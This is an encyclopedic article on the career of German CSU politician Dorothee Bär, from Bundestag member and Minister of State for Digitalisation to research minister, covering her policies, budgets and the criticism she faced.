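# Dorothee Bär's political career, from Bundestag member to German research minister

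## Studies, party offices and work in the Bundestag

Dorothee Bär, born in Bamberg on 19 April 1978, has led Germany's Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space since 6 May 2025. She belongs to the Christian Social Union (CSU), a conservative party that runs for election only in Bavaria. She entered the Bundestag, Germany's directly elected federal parliament, in October 2002, aged 24 and still without a degree, and has sat there ever since, apart from five weeks in 2005. Between 2013 and 2021 she held two junior posts in Chancellor Angela Merkel's governments. She then spent more than three years in opposition before Chancellor Friedrich Merz brought her into the cabinet.

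### Parties, seats and offices

The CSU's larger sister party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), stands in every German state except Bavaria. Because the two never compete for the same voters, their members form a single CDU/CSU parliamentary group in the Bundestag, under one chair, and the parties normally agree on a joint candidate for chancellor. Each party still has its own leader, executive and programme. The CSU's statutes, on file with the Bundeswahlleiterin (2025), the federal returning officer, forbid members to join a competing party but allow them to belong to the CDU. People who belong to both can vote within the CSU only if they have a home in Bavaria. When the two parties govern together, the coalition agreement assigns some ministries to the CSU, and in practice the CSU's chair chooses who fills them. A CSU politician like Bär therefore depends on her standing with her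 party in Munich as well as in Berlin.

In a Bundestag election, voters cast a first vote for a candidate in their constituency and a second vote for a party. The second votes determine how many seats each party gets. A party's constituency winners take their seats first, and the rest go to candidates on the ranked lists it draws up in each state. If a member elected from a list gives up the seat, the next person on that list takes it. Under a reform that first applied in 2025, winning a constituency no longer guarantees a seat. If a party wins more constituencies than its share of second votes covers, the winners with the weakest results do not enter the Bundestag.

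The titles of the government posts Bär has held are easy to confuse. A federal minister votes in cabinet and can bring bills before it. The federal president appoints ministers on the chancellor's proposal. Under the constitution, each minister runs their ministry on their own responsibility, within the chancellor's policy guidelines.

Bär was a Parliamentary State Secretary at the transport ministry from 2013 to 2018. A Parliamentary State Secretary is a member of the Bundestag who assists a minister, for example by answering questions in parliament on the minister's behalf. The holder has no vote in cabinet and decides only what the minister delegates. As research minister, Bär now has two Parliamentary State Secretaries, Silke Launert and Matthias Hauer, according to the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space's *Political Staff* page.

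From 2018 to 2021, Bär was Minister of State for Digitalisation in the Federal Chancellery (the chancellor's office). "Minister of State" is the title of Parliamentary State Secretaries who work in the Chancellery or the Foreign Office, and it does not confer ministerial rank. Bär therefore had no ministry of her own and no vote in cabinet. She has had both since May 2025, when she became research minister.

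### School, university and journalism

Bär grew up in Ebelsbach, in the rural Haßberge district of northern Bavaria. She earned a high school diploma in Grayslake, Illinois, in 1996 and the Abitur, the German university entrance qualification, at the Franz-Ludwig-Gymnasium in Bamberg in 1999. She then studied political science at the Hochschule für Politik in Munich and at the Otto-Suhr-Institut of the Free University of Berlin. The Hanns Seidel Foundation, which is close to the CSU, gave her a scholarship.

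The federal government's official *CV* for her dates these studies from 1999 to 2005, so she won her seat about halfway through them and completed the degree around the end of her first term.

She also worked as a journalist, though accounts differ on when. The Open Government Partnership's *Dorothee Bär*, a short profile from an international body that promotes transparent government, places her work for daily newspapers, radio stations and news agencies before she entered parliament. Other accounts put it after her graduation. The earlier date is more plausible, because by the time she graduated she had been in the Bundestag for most of three years, and her only break from it lasted five weeks. If so, she worked as a journalist while she was a student, and politics has been her main occupation since she was 24.

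### Rise in the CSU

Bär joined the Young Union, the joint youth organisation of the CDU and CSU, in 1992, when she was 14. She joined the CSU itself in 1994, the year she turned 16, which is the minimum age for full membership under the party's present statutes. In 1999 she joined the Young Union's board for Lower Franconia, her home region.

In 2001, aged 22 or 23, Bär moved from regional to Bavarian politics. She became chair of the Bavarian branch of the Association of Christian Democratic Students, a post she held until 2003, and joined the CSU's party executive, where she has sat ever since. She was deputy chair of the Young Union in Bavaria from 2003 to 2007, and deputy chair of the national organisation, under Philipp Mißfelder, from 2008 to 2012. The Bundestag's biography of her also lists a seat on the Haßberge district council from 2008, and in 2011 she became a deputy chair of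 the CSU in Lower Franconia.

In February 2009 Bär became deputy secretary general of the CSU. The secretary general of a German party organises its campaigns and argues its case in public, often more bluntly than the party leader. Alexander Dobrindt was then the CSU's secretary general, and Horst Seehofer was its chair. When Dobrindt became transport minister in December 2013, Bär became one of his Parliamentary State Secretaries.

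The better-supported date for the end of Bär's term as deputy secretary general is 2013, though some accounts have her in the post until February 2017. The Bundestag's biography, both of the government's CVs and the Open Government Partnership all give 2013. All four may well rest on information from Bär herself, since members of the Bundestag supply their own biographical details. But she had no obvious reason to shorten her term by four years, and she and Dobrindt both moved into government in 2013. The later date may come from an assumption that she stayed until Markus Blume took over. Blume, also a CSU politician, was deputy secretary general from 2017 to 2018, according to his biography at the Bavarian State Parliament.

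During the same years she made internet policy her subject inside the party. The Bundesregierung's *Dorothee Bär*, a government CV from her time in the Chancellery, lists her as chair of the CSU-Netzrat, a party council on internet matters, from 2010 and of CSUnet, the party's internet policy group, from 2011. She led CSUnet until 2022. These were minor offices, and most of the party's leading figures made their names in other areas, but they gave her a claim to the digital posts she later held in government.

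She has been a deputy chair of the CSU since 2017. The party's list of its executive, dated 12 December 2025 and filed with the Bundeswahlleiterin, still names her as one of five, alongside Katrin Albsteiger, Melanie Huml, Angelika Niebler and Manfred Weber. The chair is Markus Söder, who is also Bavaria's premier. The five deputies are among the executive's 42 elected members, so Bär holds her seat by election, while Dobrindt has his by right as a member of the federal government.

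### In the Bundestag

Bär entered parliament on 17 October 2002 from the CSU's Bavarian list, under her birth name, Dorothee Mantel. CSU list seats are precarious because the party usually wins almost every constituency in Bavaria, and those winners take most of the seats its second votes entitle it to. This leaves room for a number of list candidates in a good year but hardly any in a poor one.

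In the September 2005 election, the CSU's contingent fell from 58 members to 46, and Bär was not among them when the new Bundestag met. IxTheo's *Bär, Dorothee 1978-*, an authority record in a German library catalogue, dates the end of her first membership to 18 October 2005 and the start of her second to 23 November. She replaced Günther Beckstein, a senior CSU politician in Bavaria. The official biographies omit the gap and list her as a member of the Bundestag "since 2002".

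Since 2009 she has held the constituency of Bad Kissingen, which covers the districts of Bad Kissingen, Rhön-Grabfeld and Haßberge. This made her position much more secure, because the seat is about as safe as a CSU seat can be. In the 2021 election the party won 37.6 percent of second votes there, its best result in any Bavarian constituency, according to Bavaria's state election site. It averaged 31.7 percent across the state and only 22.9 percent in the north of Munich. Second votes go to the party, so these figures measure support for the CSU rather than for Bär herself.

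Her policy areas in parliament changed almost every term. From 2005 to 2009 she sat on the Committee on Foreign Affairs, and in 2008 she succeeded Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a fellow CSU member and later defence minister, as her parliamentary group's deputy spokesperson on foreign policy. She also sat on the board of trustees of the Federal Agency for Civic Education, which produces material on politics and history.

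After the 2009 election she moved to domestic matters. In the coalition talks with the liberal Free Democrats, she belonged to the working group on families, the integration of immigrants, and culture. For the next four years she sat on the committee for family affairs, senior citizens, women and youth and the committee for culture and media. She was the CDU/CSU group's spokesperson on the family affairs committee. A group spokesperson leads the group's members on a committee and presents its position in debates. Because the CDU and CSU were in government, the job also included steering the coalition's bills through the committee.

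Outside parliament, Bär sat on the supervisory board of the German Federal Film Board, which funds cinema, from 2005 to 2013 and again in 2021 and 2022. From 2009 to 2013, while working on media policy in the Bundestag, she also advised the private broadcaster RTL as a member of its programme committee.

### The 2021 campaign and opposition

Bär was still Minister of State when the CDU and CSU had to choose a candidate to succeed Merkel in the September 2021 election. She backed Söder, the leader of her own party, over Armin Laschet, the chair of the CDU. Laschet won the nomination. In early September, about three weeks before the vote and with his poll ratings low, he presented a team of eight people to campaign with him. Bär was the only CSU politician among them.

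The importance of her selection is hard to judge. Such a team resembles a shadow cabinet, but its members have no powers and no firm promise of office. The candidate also had good reason to include someone from the CSU, since he had beaten its leader to the nomination. Still, he chose someone who had supported his rival, which suggests that the CDU's leadership also regarded her as one of the CSU's more presentable national figures. The Social Democrats came first in the election and formed a government without the CDU and CSU. Bär's post in the Chancellery ended on 8 December 2021.

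That same month she became one of the deputy chairs of the CDU/CSU parliamentary group, responsible for family and culture. She returned in a more senior position to the subjects of her 2009 to 2013 term, after eight years in digital policy. A deputy group chair oversees the group's legislative work in a set of policy areas and coordinates the spokespeople who deal with them. The position is influential when the group belongs to the governing majority. In opposition, a deputy chair can prepare motions and bills, but the government's majority can vote them down, which leaves mostly public and parliamentary debate. Speaking time in the chamber is also short. A speech Bär gave on the evening of 31 January 2025, in the last weeks before the next election, lasted four minutes and five seconds.

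The post did, however, bring her into regular contact with Merz, the next chancellor. Ralph Brinkhaus chaired the group when she started, but Merz replaced him in 2022, and she was one of Merz's deputies for about three years. After the CDU and CSU won the election of February 2025, she joined the steering group that negotiated a coalition with the Social Democrats under Merz's leadership. She became research minister on 6 May, and her predecessor, Cem Özdemir, handed over to her at the ministry in Berlin the next day (Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space, *Dorothee Bär is the new Minister of Research, Technology and Space*, 2025).

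## Digital policy in the Merkel governments, 2013 to 2021

In autumn 2013, Bär and Brigitte Zypries of the Social Democrats (SPD) led the working group on digital policy in the coalition talks between the CDU/CSU and the SPD. These working groups draft the chapters of a coalition agreement, and the party leaders settle whatever the groups cannot. Bär's eight years in government began on 17 December 2013, when she became Parliamentary State Secretary at the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure. In that post she helped to carry out the programme she had helped to draft.

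### Transport and broadband, 2013 to 2018

Merkel's third government had just added "digital infrastructure" to the ministry's name and moved broadband there from the economy ministry. The economy ministry still supervised the telecoms regulator, and the interior ministry remained responsible for the digitalisation of public administration. The three ministries shared responsibility for the Digital Agenda 2014–2017, the government's digital programme for that term. The minister, Alexander Dobrindt, therefore controlled only part of digital policy, and Bär controlled none of it in her own right. She could negotiate on the ministry's behalf and hand funding notices to local councils, but Dobrindt controlled the budget.

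In January 2014 Bär also became the government's coordinator for freight transport and logistics. The coordinator is the industry's contact in government and tries to align the ministries whose decisions affect hauliers, railways and ports, but cannot overrule them. This was the part of her job furthest from the internet policy she was known for. The ministry was also responsible for video games, which were closer to that field, and in 2017 she sat on the jury of the German Computer Games Award.

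The main test of the ministry's digital work was the 2013 coalition agreement's promise to give every household in Germany access to a connection of at least 50 megabits per second by 2018. Operators could be expected to build such networks for profit in towns. In autumn 2015, the ministry opened a subsidy programme for the places where they would not, mostly rural ones like Bär's own constituency. It paid local authorities to cover the gap between a network's cost and what an operator could earn from it. A 2016 law also required builders of new roads and housing estates to lay fibre or empty ducts for it.

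The government missed the target. At the end of 2018, about 88 percent of households could get 50 megabits per second, and rural areas were furthest behind. The Free Democrats, then in opposition, cited a digitalisation index from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS (FDP, 2019). They said full coverage would take another six years at the pace the researchers had measured, and would not come before 2021 even on the newest figures.

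The target was also poorly designed, because operators could reach 50 megabits by upgrading old copper telephone lines, which was cheaper and quicker than laying fibre but left less room for higher speeds later. Germany could therefore make steady progress towards its goal and still have few fibre connections. It is hard to determine how much responsibility Bär bears for this. Dobrindt made the decisions, but she had co-led the talks on digital policy and represented the ministry's broadband policy in public for more than four years.

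### A new post in the Chancellery

After the 2017 election Bär again led the coalition talks on digital policy, this time with Helge Braun of the CDU and Lars Klingbeil of the SPD. Business associations had been calling for a digital ministry, but the coalition instead created the post of Minister of State for Digitalisation in the Chancellery. Bär took up the post on 14 March 2018.

The argument for the post was that responsibility for digital policy was scattered across the government and nobody coordinated it. A Bundestag commission of inquiry had criticised the government's structures on this point as early as 2013. In September 2018, the federal government argued against a full ministry in a reply to the right-wing AfD, saying that digital policy cuts across every field and cannot sensibly be separated from the ministries' own subjects (Bundesregierung 2018). On this view, transport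 officials understand self-driving cars better than a digital ministry would. The argument has some force, but it also suited ministries that did not want to give up any responsibilities.

Industry reacted with qualified approval. BITMi, an association of medium-sized IT companies, welcomed the appointment of an experienced digital politician, but criticised the lack of a ministry and left open whether a Minister of State would be enough. On 5 March, before Bär had started, Bitkom (2018), the much larger association of the digital industry, called her a proven expert and said the office needed full rights and resources. In particular, it wanted a "digital reservation" over every law that touched on digital questions, modelled on the finance ministry's reservation over spending. Other ministries would then have had to take Bär's objections into account when drafting bills, but she never got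 this power.

Her resources were small as well. In autumn 2018 the FDP asked how many posts the Chancellery had created for digitalisation. The Bundesregierung (2018) answered on 2 November that there were 31 new posts that year, five of them for Bär's office. It had filled 17 by then, 13 of them with people who already worked for the federal government. The Chancellery also had a new department for political planning, innovation and digital policy, but Eva Christiansen headed it, and it belonged to the area run by Braun, who was head of the Chancellery with the rank of a federal minister. The budget lines listed for this department totalled about 1.04 million euros for 2018, and it had requested about 2.39 million for 2019.

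The ministries Bär coordinated had more staff and money than she did, as well as the right to draft laws. The labour ministry planned to spend 3 million euros in 2019 on a single think tank on digital work, and the interior and defence ministries had together set aside 50 million euros for a new agency for innovation in cybersecurity. Several ministries were also enlarging their digital staff when Bär began, and their capacity was growing faster than hers. The health ministry set up a department for digitalisation in April 2018, the interior ministry combined its digital units into one in May, and the agriculture ministry added a subdivision in September.

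### The cabinet committee and the councils

The government coordinated digital policy mainly through a cabinet committee on digitalisation, usually called the digital cabinet. In a podcast published on 23 June 2018, Chancellor Merkel said that nearly every ministry was dealing with digitalisation in its own field and that the committee would combine and focus the work (Bundesregierung, 2018). It first met four days later. Merkel chaired it, and all the federal ministers, Bär and the government's spokesperson, Steffen Seibert, had permanent seats, according to *BDI expects a clear line in digital policy*, a news item from the Hannover Messe industrial trade fair.

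Bär attended the committee's meetings with the ministers and prepared them with the ministries' state secretaries, which gave her influence over the agenda. But the committee had met only six times by June 2021, about once every six months, and the cabinet also discussed digital policy at two retreats. The government could adopt strategies and check on progress at these meetings, but they were too infrequent to settle everyday disputes between ministries.

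The Digital Council, one of two advisory councils with similar names that started in 2018, advised the whole government. Katrin Suder, a former state secretary at the defence ministry, chaired its ten members from research and business. The government told the AfD that the council had no budget or powers and did not need them. Bär had told the *Frankfurter Rundschau* that the council would make it easier for the chancellor to overcome resistance within the government. The AfD cited this remark and asked whose resistance she meant, but the government did not name anyone.

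Bär chaired the Innovation Council, her own initiative, with Frank Thelen, an investor known from a television show about start-ups. The council first met in the Chancellery in May 2018 and gave her direct contact with company founders. Its effect on policy is harder to identify, and the government left it out when it listed her work in 2021.

### The strategies of November 2018

The cabinet adopted two strategies at a retreat in Potsdam in mid-November 2018. Bär was closely associated with both, though ministries had supplied most of the content.

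The first was the Bundesregierung's *Digitalisierung gestalten* (2018), an implementation strategy for digital policy as a whole. It has five fields of action:

- digital skills
- infrastructure and equipment
- innovation and digital transformation
- society in the digital age
- the modern state

The strategy listed projects under each field that the ministries had chosen themselves, each with a lead ministry, goals and steps. The largest in the field of digital skills was the *DigitalPakt Schule*, a programme led by the education ministry to equip about 43,000 schools with networks and devices, with up to 5 billion euros over five years. Many of the projects already had money in the government's financial plan, so the strategy was largely a collection of existing plans in a common format. It added a public list that the Chancellery kept up to date and that others could use to measure the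 government.

Inclusion in the government's digital strategy was also voluntary. In early 2019 the Greens pointed to digital projects in the coalition agreement that the strategy lacked. Their questions appear with the government's reply in *„Umsetzungsstrategie zur Gestaltung des digitalen Wandels“ ohne diverse digitalpolitische Vorhaben* (Bundesregierung, 2019). By June 2021 the government reported that more than 90 percent of the strategy's steps were under way or complete, and that about 8 percent were still in planning or untouched. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because it combines finished work with work that had only started, and because the ministries had set the steps themselves.

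The economy, research and labour ministries jointly wrote the second strategy, which concerned artificial intelligence. A week later, Bär (2018) explained in *Brief aus BÄRlin*, her newsletter to CSU supporters, that the federal government wanted to provide about 3 billion euros by 2025, mostly for research, and expected private investors to match it. The government also hoped to improve the transfer of research into industrial use, which was a weak point. The newsletter mistakenly listed the digital strategy's five fields as those of the AI strategy. Bär promoted AI in public that year, including in an interview, but she had no formal role in the strategy beyond taking part in discussions.

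### What Bär led herself

In 2021 the Greens asked which digital projects Bär had been in charge of. The Bundesregierung (2021) answered that each ministry takes the lead in its own field and that the Chancellery coordinates. Bär's task was to urge ministries to make progress or mediate between them. The government gave sixteen examples of her commitment but did not describe her as having the lead in any of them.

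Some of the examples are broad, such as a "continuing dialogue" with citizens and the media, but others are more specific. She supported the #WirVsVirus hackathon of 2020, in which volunteers developed digital ideas for the pandemic, and programmes that brought outside specialists into ministries for a few months. She followed the development of the Corona-Warn-App, Germany's contact-tracing app, and mediated between EU countries so that their apps would work together. She also lobbied the federal states to let people use an electronic identity for public services.

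Her contribution is difficult to separate from Braun's. The Greens had also asked about him, and the government credited him with nine achievements. Six overlap with Bär's list, including the digital strategy, the government's data strategy, the hackathon and the work on digital identities. Where both were involved, Braun had the department and the cabinet vote. Only his list includes the founding of DigitalService4Germany, the federal government's software unit, which had 33 employees by June 2021 and was building services that people could use.

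The clearest result of Bär's own initiative was a change in the advertising rules for influencers, people who earn money from their following on social media. Courts had disagreed about when influencers must label a post as advertising, and some influencers had received costly warning letters over posts for which nobody had paid them. On 20 November 2018 Bär brought influencers together with officials from the justice and economy ministries and a media regulator. She argued that judges were applying old templates to a new business, and suggested using a bill on abusive warning letters to help. The change came instead in a consumer protection law of 2021, under which a post that recommends someone else's product does not count as advertising if the influencer received nothing in return. The justice ministry was responsible for the law, but Bär had raised the problem and continued to pursue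 it. This modest success shows how her position allowed her to pick a neglected subject and persuade a ministry to act.

### The air taxi episode

Most Germans came to know Bär through a television interview she gave before taking office. On 5 March 2018, the day her appointment became public, she appeared on *heute journal*, the evening news programme of the public broadcaster ZDF. To show that digital policy is about more than broadband, she mentioned the possibility of travelling by air taxi. ZDF posted the clip on Twitter the same evening.

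Bär's mention of air taxis, small electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry a few passengers over short distances, drew immediate mockery. The idea sounded like science fiction to many viewers, and Bär had just spent four years at the ministry responsible for broadband, while German villages were still waiting for a fast connection.

Bär kept promoting air taxis. That summer, the German technology blog Basic Thinking summarized her reasoning that companies in Germany had too little room to develop digital technologies, and that political support for air taxis could change that in at least one field. German firms were among the early developers. Thelen, who chaired the Innovation Council with Bär, was an investor in Lilium, near Munich. Daimler had invested in Volocopter, in Bruchsal, which was testing its aircraft in Dubai. In June 2018 Bär, Transport Minister Andreas Scheuer,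 Ingolstadt's mayor and managers from Audi and Airbus signed a letter of intent for test flights around the city.

Other objections concerned urban transport rather than broadband. Oliver Lah, a transport researcher at the Wuppertal Institute, considered private aircraft neither a sensible nor a desirable way to travel in cities. Shared air taxis only partly met this objection, since hardly any design had room for more than four passengers, too few to reduce road traffic noticeably.

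Bavaria's state government sided with Bär and adopted a "Bavarian Air Mobility Strategy" to make the state a leading place to build and use air taxis. Hannover Messe reported that the measures were a test site, the development of two drive systems with trials from 2020, and the purchase of a Dornier Do 228, a small propeller aircraft. Premier Markus Söder said there was "nothing ridiculous" about the idea.

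The air taxi businesses did not succeed. Lilium filed for insolvency in autumn 2024, after the federal government failed to get a loan guarantee through the Bundestag's budget committee. It filed again in February 2025 after a rescue by private investors collapsed, and the American manufacturer Archer bought its patents later that year. Volocopter filed for insolvency in December 2024, and Diamond Aircraft, a Chinese-owned Austrian manufacturer, took over the business in 2025. Audi and Airbus had already given up their joint project in 2019, and Airbus halted work on its own air taxi in early 2025. None of these companies had started a regular passenger service in Germany.

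Bär was right that air taxis were a serious field of engineering and that German companies were well placed in it in 2018, but she was too optimistic about how soon air taxis would become a business. The complaint about broadband concerned what a digital minister should care about first, so it does not depend on whether she was right about them.

### Criticism and Bär's answer

The FDP made that complaint its main line of attack. In March 2019 Bär and Scheuer posed in Ingolstadt beside an Airbus air taxi. Manuel Höferlin, the FDP's digital policy spokesperson, told them to give everyone fast internet instead of producing "glossy photos". His colleague Frank Sitta added that fibre was spreading very slowly, gaps in mobile coverage were still part of daily life and the allocation of 5G frequencies was in chaos. This was fair criticism of Scheuer, but Bär by then had no authority over fibre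 or frequencies, so in her case it applied better to her previous job.

The FDP also objected to the structure of the government's digital policy, which its 2018 questions had described as an impenetrable tangle of commissions, councils and departments. Bär's post was meant to fix this, but a dispute over spending information showed how little she could do. The Bundestag's digital committee wanted an overview of what the ministries spent on digital policy. In questions that accompany the Bundesregierung's *Digitalpolitischer Bundeshaushalt 2021* (2021), the Greens said Bär was again unable to supply one after the committee discussed the matter in October 2020. Only three of 14 ministries had sent written reports, and they had marked them for official use only. The Greens had reason to be annoyed, since the government had answered a similar question earlier that year. The simplest explanation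 is that ministries could ignore a request from Bär without consequence, a situation Bitkom had warned about in 2018.

At a conference in November 2018, Bär argued that digitalisation has to begin with a change in people's thinking, and that established business models and institutions can change only after that. On this view, a Minister of State who travels, explains and brings people together is doing the essential work, and air taxis are a way of getting people to think bigger. In 2021 the government credited her with raising the standing of digital policy, but when the Greens asked whether her post had enough powers and resources, it left the question to the next government.

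### The end of the post

Olaf Scholz's SPD-led government took office on 8 December 2021, and the post of Minister of State for Digitalisation ceased to exist the same day. Scholz divided the Chancellery's digital tasks among the ministries. Operational digital projects went to the transport ministry, which became the Ministry for Digital and Transport under Volker Wissing of the FDP. The interior ministry took over the strategic management of federal IT. Wissing's ministry also received telecommunications, most general digital policy and 38 staff from the economy ministry, which in turn took over responsibility for video games.

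The CDU/CSU group, of which Bär was now a deputy chair, asked why Scholz had not put all digital responsibilities into one ministry. The Bundesregierung (2022) replied that digitalisation affects every area of life and therefore every ministry. The Merkel government had given a similar reason in 2018 for not creating a digital ministry. The industry association Bitkom (2024) was also dissatisfied with the new arrangement, and in November 2024 it still found the main responsibilities spread so widely that the ministries could hardly benefit from one another's work.

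## The research ministry since May 2025

The Merz government created the separate digital ministry that its two predecessors had argued against, and Merz gave it to Karsten Wildberger, a former retail executive. Bär, who had sat in the CDU/CSU's steering group for the coalition talks, received the research ministry, one of three ministries that the coalition agreement assigned to the CSU. She is the first CSU politician to run it or one of its forerunners since Siegfried Balke left the nuclear energy ministry in 1962.

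When Bär took over from Özdemir on 7 May 2025, she promised "huge investments" in research and development. She also welcomed the return of space policy to the ministry, according to the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space.

### What the ministry lost and gained

Özdemir had led a Ministry of Education and Research. On 6 May Merz issued a decree that renamed it and redrew its responsibilities. Schools, vocational training and lifelong learning went to Karin Prien's education and family ministry. Bär's ministry kept universities and research and took over space policy, mainly from the economy ministry.

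In August 2025 the government gave details in *100-Tage-Bilanz von Bundesministerin Dorothee Bär und Zuschnitt des Bundesministeriums* (Bundesregierung, 2025), its answer to questions from the Greens. The transport ministry handed Bär's ministry responsibility for satellite navigation and the EU's earth observation programme Copernicus, but kept the German Weather Service. It also transferred the funding of "advanced air mobility", a field that includes air taxis, which had brought Bär much mockery in 2018.

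A hundred days after the decree, the talks with the economy ministry were still unfinished. The Greens worried that the government was losing time working out who was responsible for what. They also expected friction where the two ministries' policy areas meet, for example in the transition from school to university.

On 30 April 2026, the government gave staff figures in its reply to another set of questions from the Greens, *Bilanz des ersten Regierungsjahres der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The economy ministry had transferred 44.5 posts to Bär's ministry and the transport ministry nine, while her ministry had transferred 171.5 to Prien's. These transfers alone reduced the research ministry by 118 posts, out of a staff of roughly 1,500. The government also abolished the post of coordinator for aerospace. Bär now does the space part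 of that job herself, with a department for space and security. The AfD later also asked about staff and structure, and the government answered in November, according to the Bundestag's *Strukturelle Änderungen im Forschungsministerium* (2026).

Bär can decide which research projects her ministry funds, but her freedom is limited because much of the money is committed for years. The federal government and the states jointly finance the large research organisations, such as the Max Planck Society, under an agreement that runs from 2021 to 2030. The states are also responsible for the universities.

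### The budget

The ministry's budget is 21.82 billion euros for 2026 and 21.97 billion in the government's draft for 2027, according to Hausding (2026), in *Forschungsetat für 2027 im Vergleich zum aktuellen Jahr auf gleichem Niveau*. This 0.7 percent increase is a small cut in real terms if prices rise faster than that. Bär had requested 22.4 billion euros for 2025, according to her budget speech to the Bundestag, published by the Bundesregierung. The years are hard to compare, though, because tasks were still moving between ministries.

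Two special funds outside the regular budget, one for infrastructure and climate protection and one for the climate transition, add about 1.6 billion euros in 2026. The main dispute is over how to count this money. In questions printed in the Bundesregierung's *Forschungsförderung des Bundes ressortübergreifend* (2025), the AfD counted only the core budget for research and universities, which it put at about 16.5 billion euros in the 2026 draft, and complained that it had stayed around 16 billion for years. Bär has repeatedly replied that other money counts too. She has a point, since the special funds pay for real projects, but they are temporary, so universities and institutes cannot easily plan permanent jobs around them.

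The coalition also wants business and the state together to spend at least 3.5 percent of economic output on research and development by 2030. The Greens asked what share of this the federal government had added since Bär took office. The government said that nobody can calculate such a share, because the official measure counts spending by where the research takes place, not by who pays for it. This is correct, but the government's answer also mentions a second survey that counts spending by funder, which it could have used to show whether federal spending had risen.

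### The programme of May 2025

Bär presented her plans to the Bundestag on 15 May 2025, in *Rede der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt, Dorothee Bär* (2025). She joked that anyone who could not remember the ministry's new abbreviation, BMFTR, should add vowels to the last three letters and read "future".

She argued that Germany had no growth and was struggling to keep up in many new technologies, which put its prosperity and sovereignty at risk. She concluded that the time for naysaying, small-mindedness and avoiding every risk was over. She had made a similar appeal as Minister of State, but now she had a large budget to support it.

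Bär wanted all technology and innovation policy, including space, "in one hand". The phrase was an exaggeration even then, because the same government had just set up a digital ministry. Other ministries also kept responsibility for laws that matter to researchers. For instance, the agriculture ministry oversees the genetic engineering act, so Bär cannot ease its rules for laboratories on her own.

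The second large promise was an "innovation freedom" law to cut bureaucracy in research funding, make research data easier to use and allow more *Reallabore*. These are test sites where companies and researchers try out a technology under real conditions for a limited time, with exemptions from some rules. The head of SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, divides the work into a "chocolate factory" (funding bold ideas) and a "galley" (rowing against paralysing bureaucracy). Bär borrowed this comparison to say that she wanted more of the first.

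In much of the speech, she tried to show rural voters that space research is useful to them. Her examples included Velcro and the barcode, but inventors had patented both before the first satellite flew in 1957. She also promised a video games unit in the ministry and more research on women's health.

### One bill in a year

By the end of April 2026 Bär had brought one bill to cabinet. The Bundesregierung named five laws that her ministry plans for this parliamentary term:

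| Law | Purpose | Stage at the end of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the Science Freedom Act | Loosen the rule that stops publicly funded research institutes from paying staff better than the federal government does | In parliament |
| Research Data Act | Give researchers secure legal access to public-sector data | Ministries negotiating over a draft; cabinet decision planned for summer 2026 |
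| Reform of BAföG, the state support for students | Among other things, raise the housing allowance to 440 euros a month | Under negotiation within the government |
| Innovation Freedom Act | Cut bureaucracy for research and innovation | Announced |
| Reform of fixed-term contracts in academia | Modernise the rules on temporary jobs | Announced |

The coalition agreement set a deadline of the end of 2025 for the Research Data Act. Bär's ministry sent its draft to the other ministries on 29 December, and the cabinet had not discussed it by the deadline. The delay is harder to excuse because the previous government had already begun work on the law.

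BAföG was more awkward for her personally. The Greens recalled that while campaigning in 2021, she had promised students and school pupils financial relief within 100 days of taking over the government. After almost a year in office, she was still negotiating the reform, the first part of which was supposed to help students from the winter semester of 2026.

In its defence, the government says the coalition agreement gives this ministry few laws to write and concentrates on strategies. That is fair for a funding ministry, but the innovation freedom law was the main part of Bär's promise on bureaucracy. The Greens noticed that the bill was not on the ministry's website, which lists bills once consultation with other ministries, the states and associations has begun.

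The ministry eased some grant rules without new laws. Simplified rules now apply to grants below 90,000 euros, up from 50,000. Recipients can now get lump sums without accounting for every item, as long as they confirm that they spent the money properly. In suitable programmes, officials may draw lots between equally good applications to speed up decisions. It is difficult to tell how much time these changes save. The ministry does not record how many applications it handles entirely digitally, and between May 2025 and April 2026 it carried out no further "practice checks", in which officials test rules with the people who have to apply them.

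### The High-Tech Agenda

Bär's main project is the High-Tech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted on 30 July 2025. In her foreword to the BMFTR's *Hightech Agenda Deutschland*, she wrote that Germany must become a top technology country again and that sovereignty does not mean giving up partnerships. The agenda gives priority to six key technologies:

- artificial intelligence
- quantum technologies
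- microelectronics
- biotechnology
- fusion and climate-neutral energy generation
- technologies for climate-neutral mobility

It also covers "strategic research fields" such as health, aerospace, security and the oceans. Earlier governments had high-tech strategies too, but the federal government says this one shortens the list of priorities and adds a roadmap for each key technology.

The ministry prepared the roadmaps in "partner dialogues" with researchers, companies and associations. At one on batteries in January 2026, Volkswagen's battery company PowerCo and the manufacturer Varta met with research institutes. Participants were to propose milestones, identify markets and work out who could contribute what. The cabinet presented roadmaps for all six technologies in May 2026, as the trade site Bionity reported in *Bundesregierung veröffentlicht Technologie-Roadmaps für sechs Schlüsseltechnologien*.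 The government intends to update them regularly, and most of the work they describe has yet to be done.

The Bundesregierung gave the following approximate figures for the ministry's direct funding, here rounded to millions of euros:

| Key technology | Paid out in 2025 | Paid out in 2026, to 1 April | Committed at 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 204 | 30 | 178 |
| Quantum technologies | 239 | 19 | 205 |
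| Microelectronics | 104 | 13 | 83 |
| Biotechnology | 426 | 71 | 429 |
| Fusion and climate-neutral energy | 356 | 33 | 341 |
| Climate-neutral mobility | 144 | 16 | 161 |
| Total | 1,473 | 182 | 1,398 |

These sums are substantial, but they are a poor guide to the agenda itself. The 2025 column starts on 1 January, four months before Bär took office and seven before the cabinet adopted the agenda, so it must include a good deal of older funding. The government added that the figures exclude the strategic research fields and the basic funding of research institutes. It also admitted that it had released some money, especially from the infrastructure fund, too late for the ministry to spend everything it had planned for 2025.

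The same answer contains a more informative list of 50 individual measures for the six key technologies, all marked as started. Of these, 23 had begun before 6 May 2025 and 27 afterwards, so more than half are new, which is better than the Greens' criticism would suggest. But the threshold for "started" is low, since a measure can count once the ministry has published funding rules or begun work on a white paper. Bringing large European AI computing centres to Germany is also marked as started, although it was still in preparation.

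In health research, one of the strategic fields, the ministry is spending 50 million euros a year from 2026 to 2035 on illnesses that follow infections, such as ME/CFS, a severe and long-lasting form of exhaustion. Bär (2026) told the Bundestag on 22 April that 90 million euros, or 100 million with the health ministry's share, were available in this parliamentary term for women's health and for research that takes account of sex differences.

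### Fusion and space

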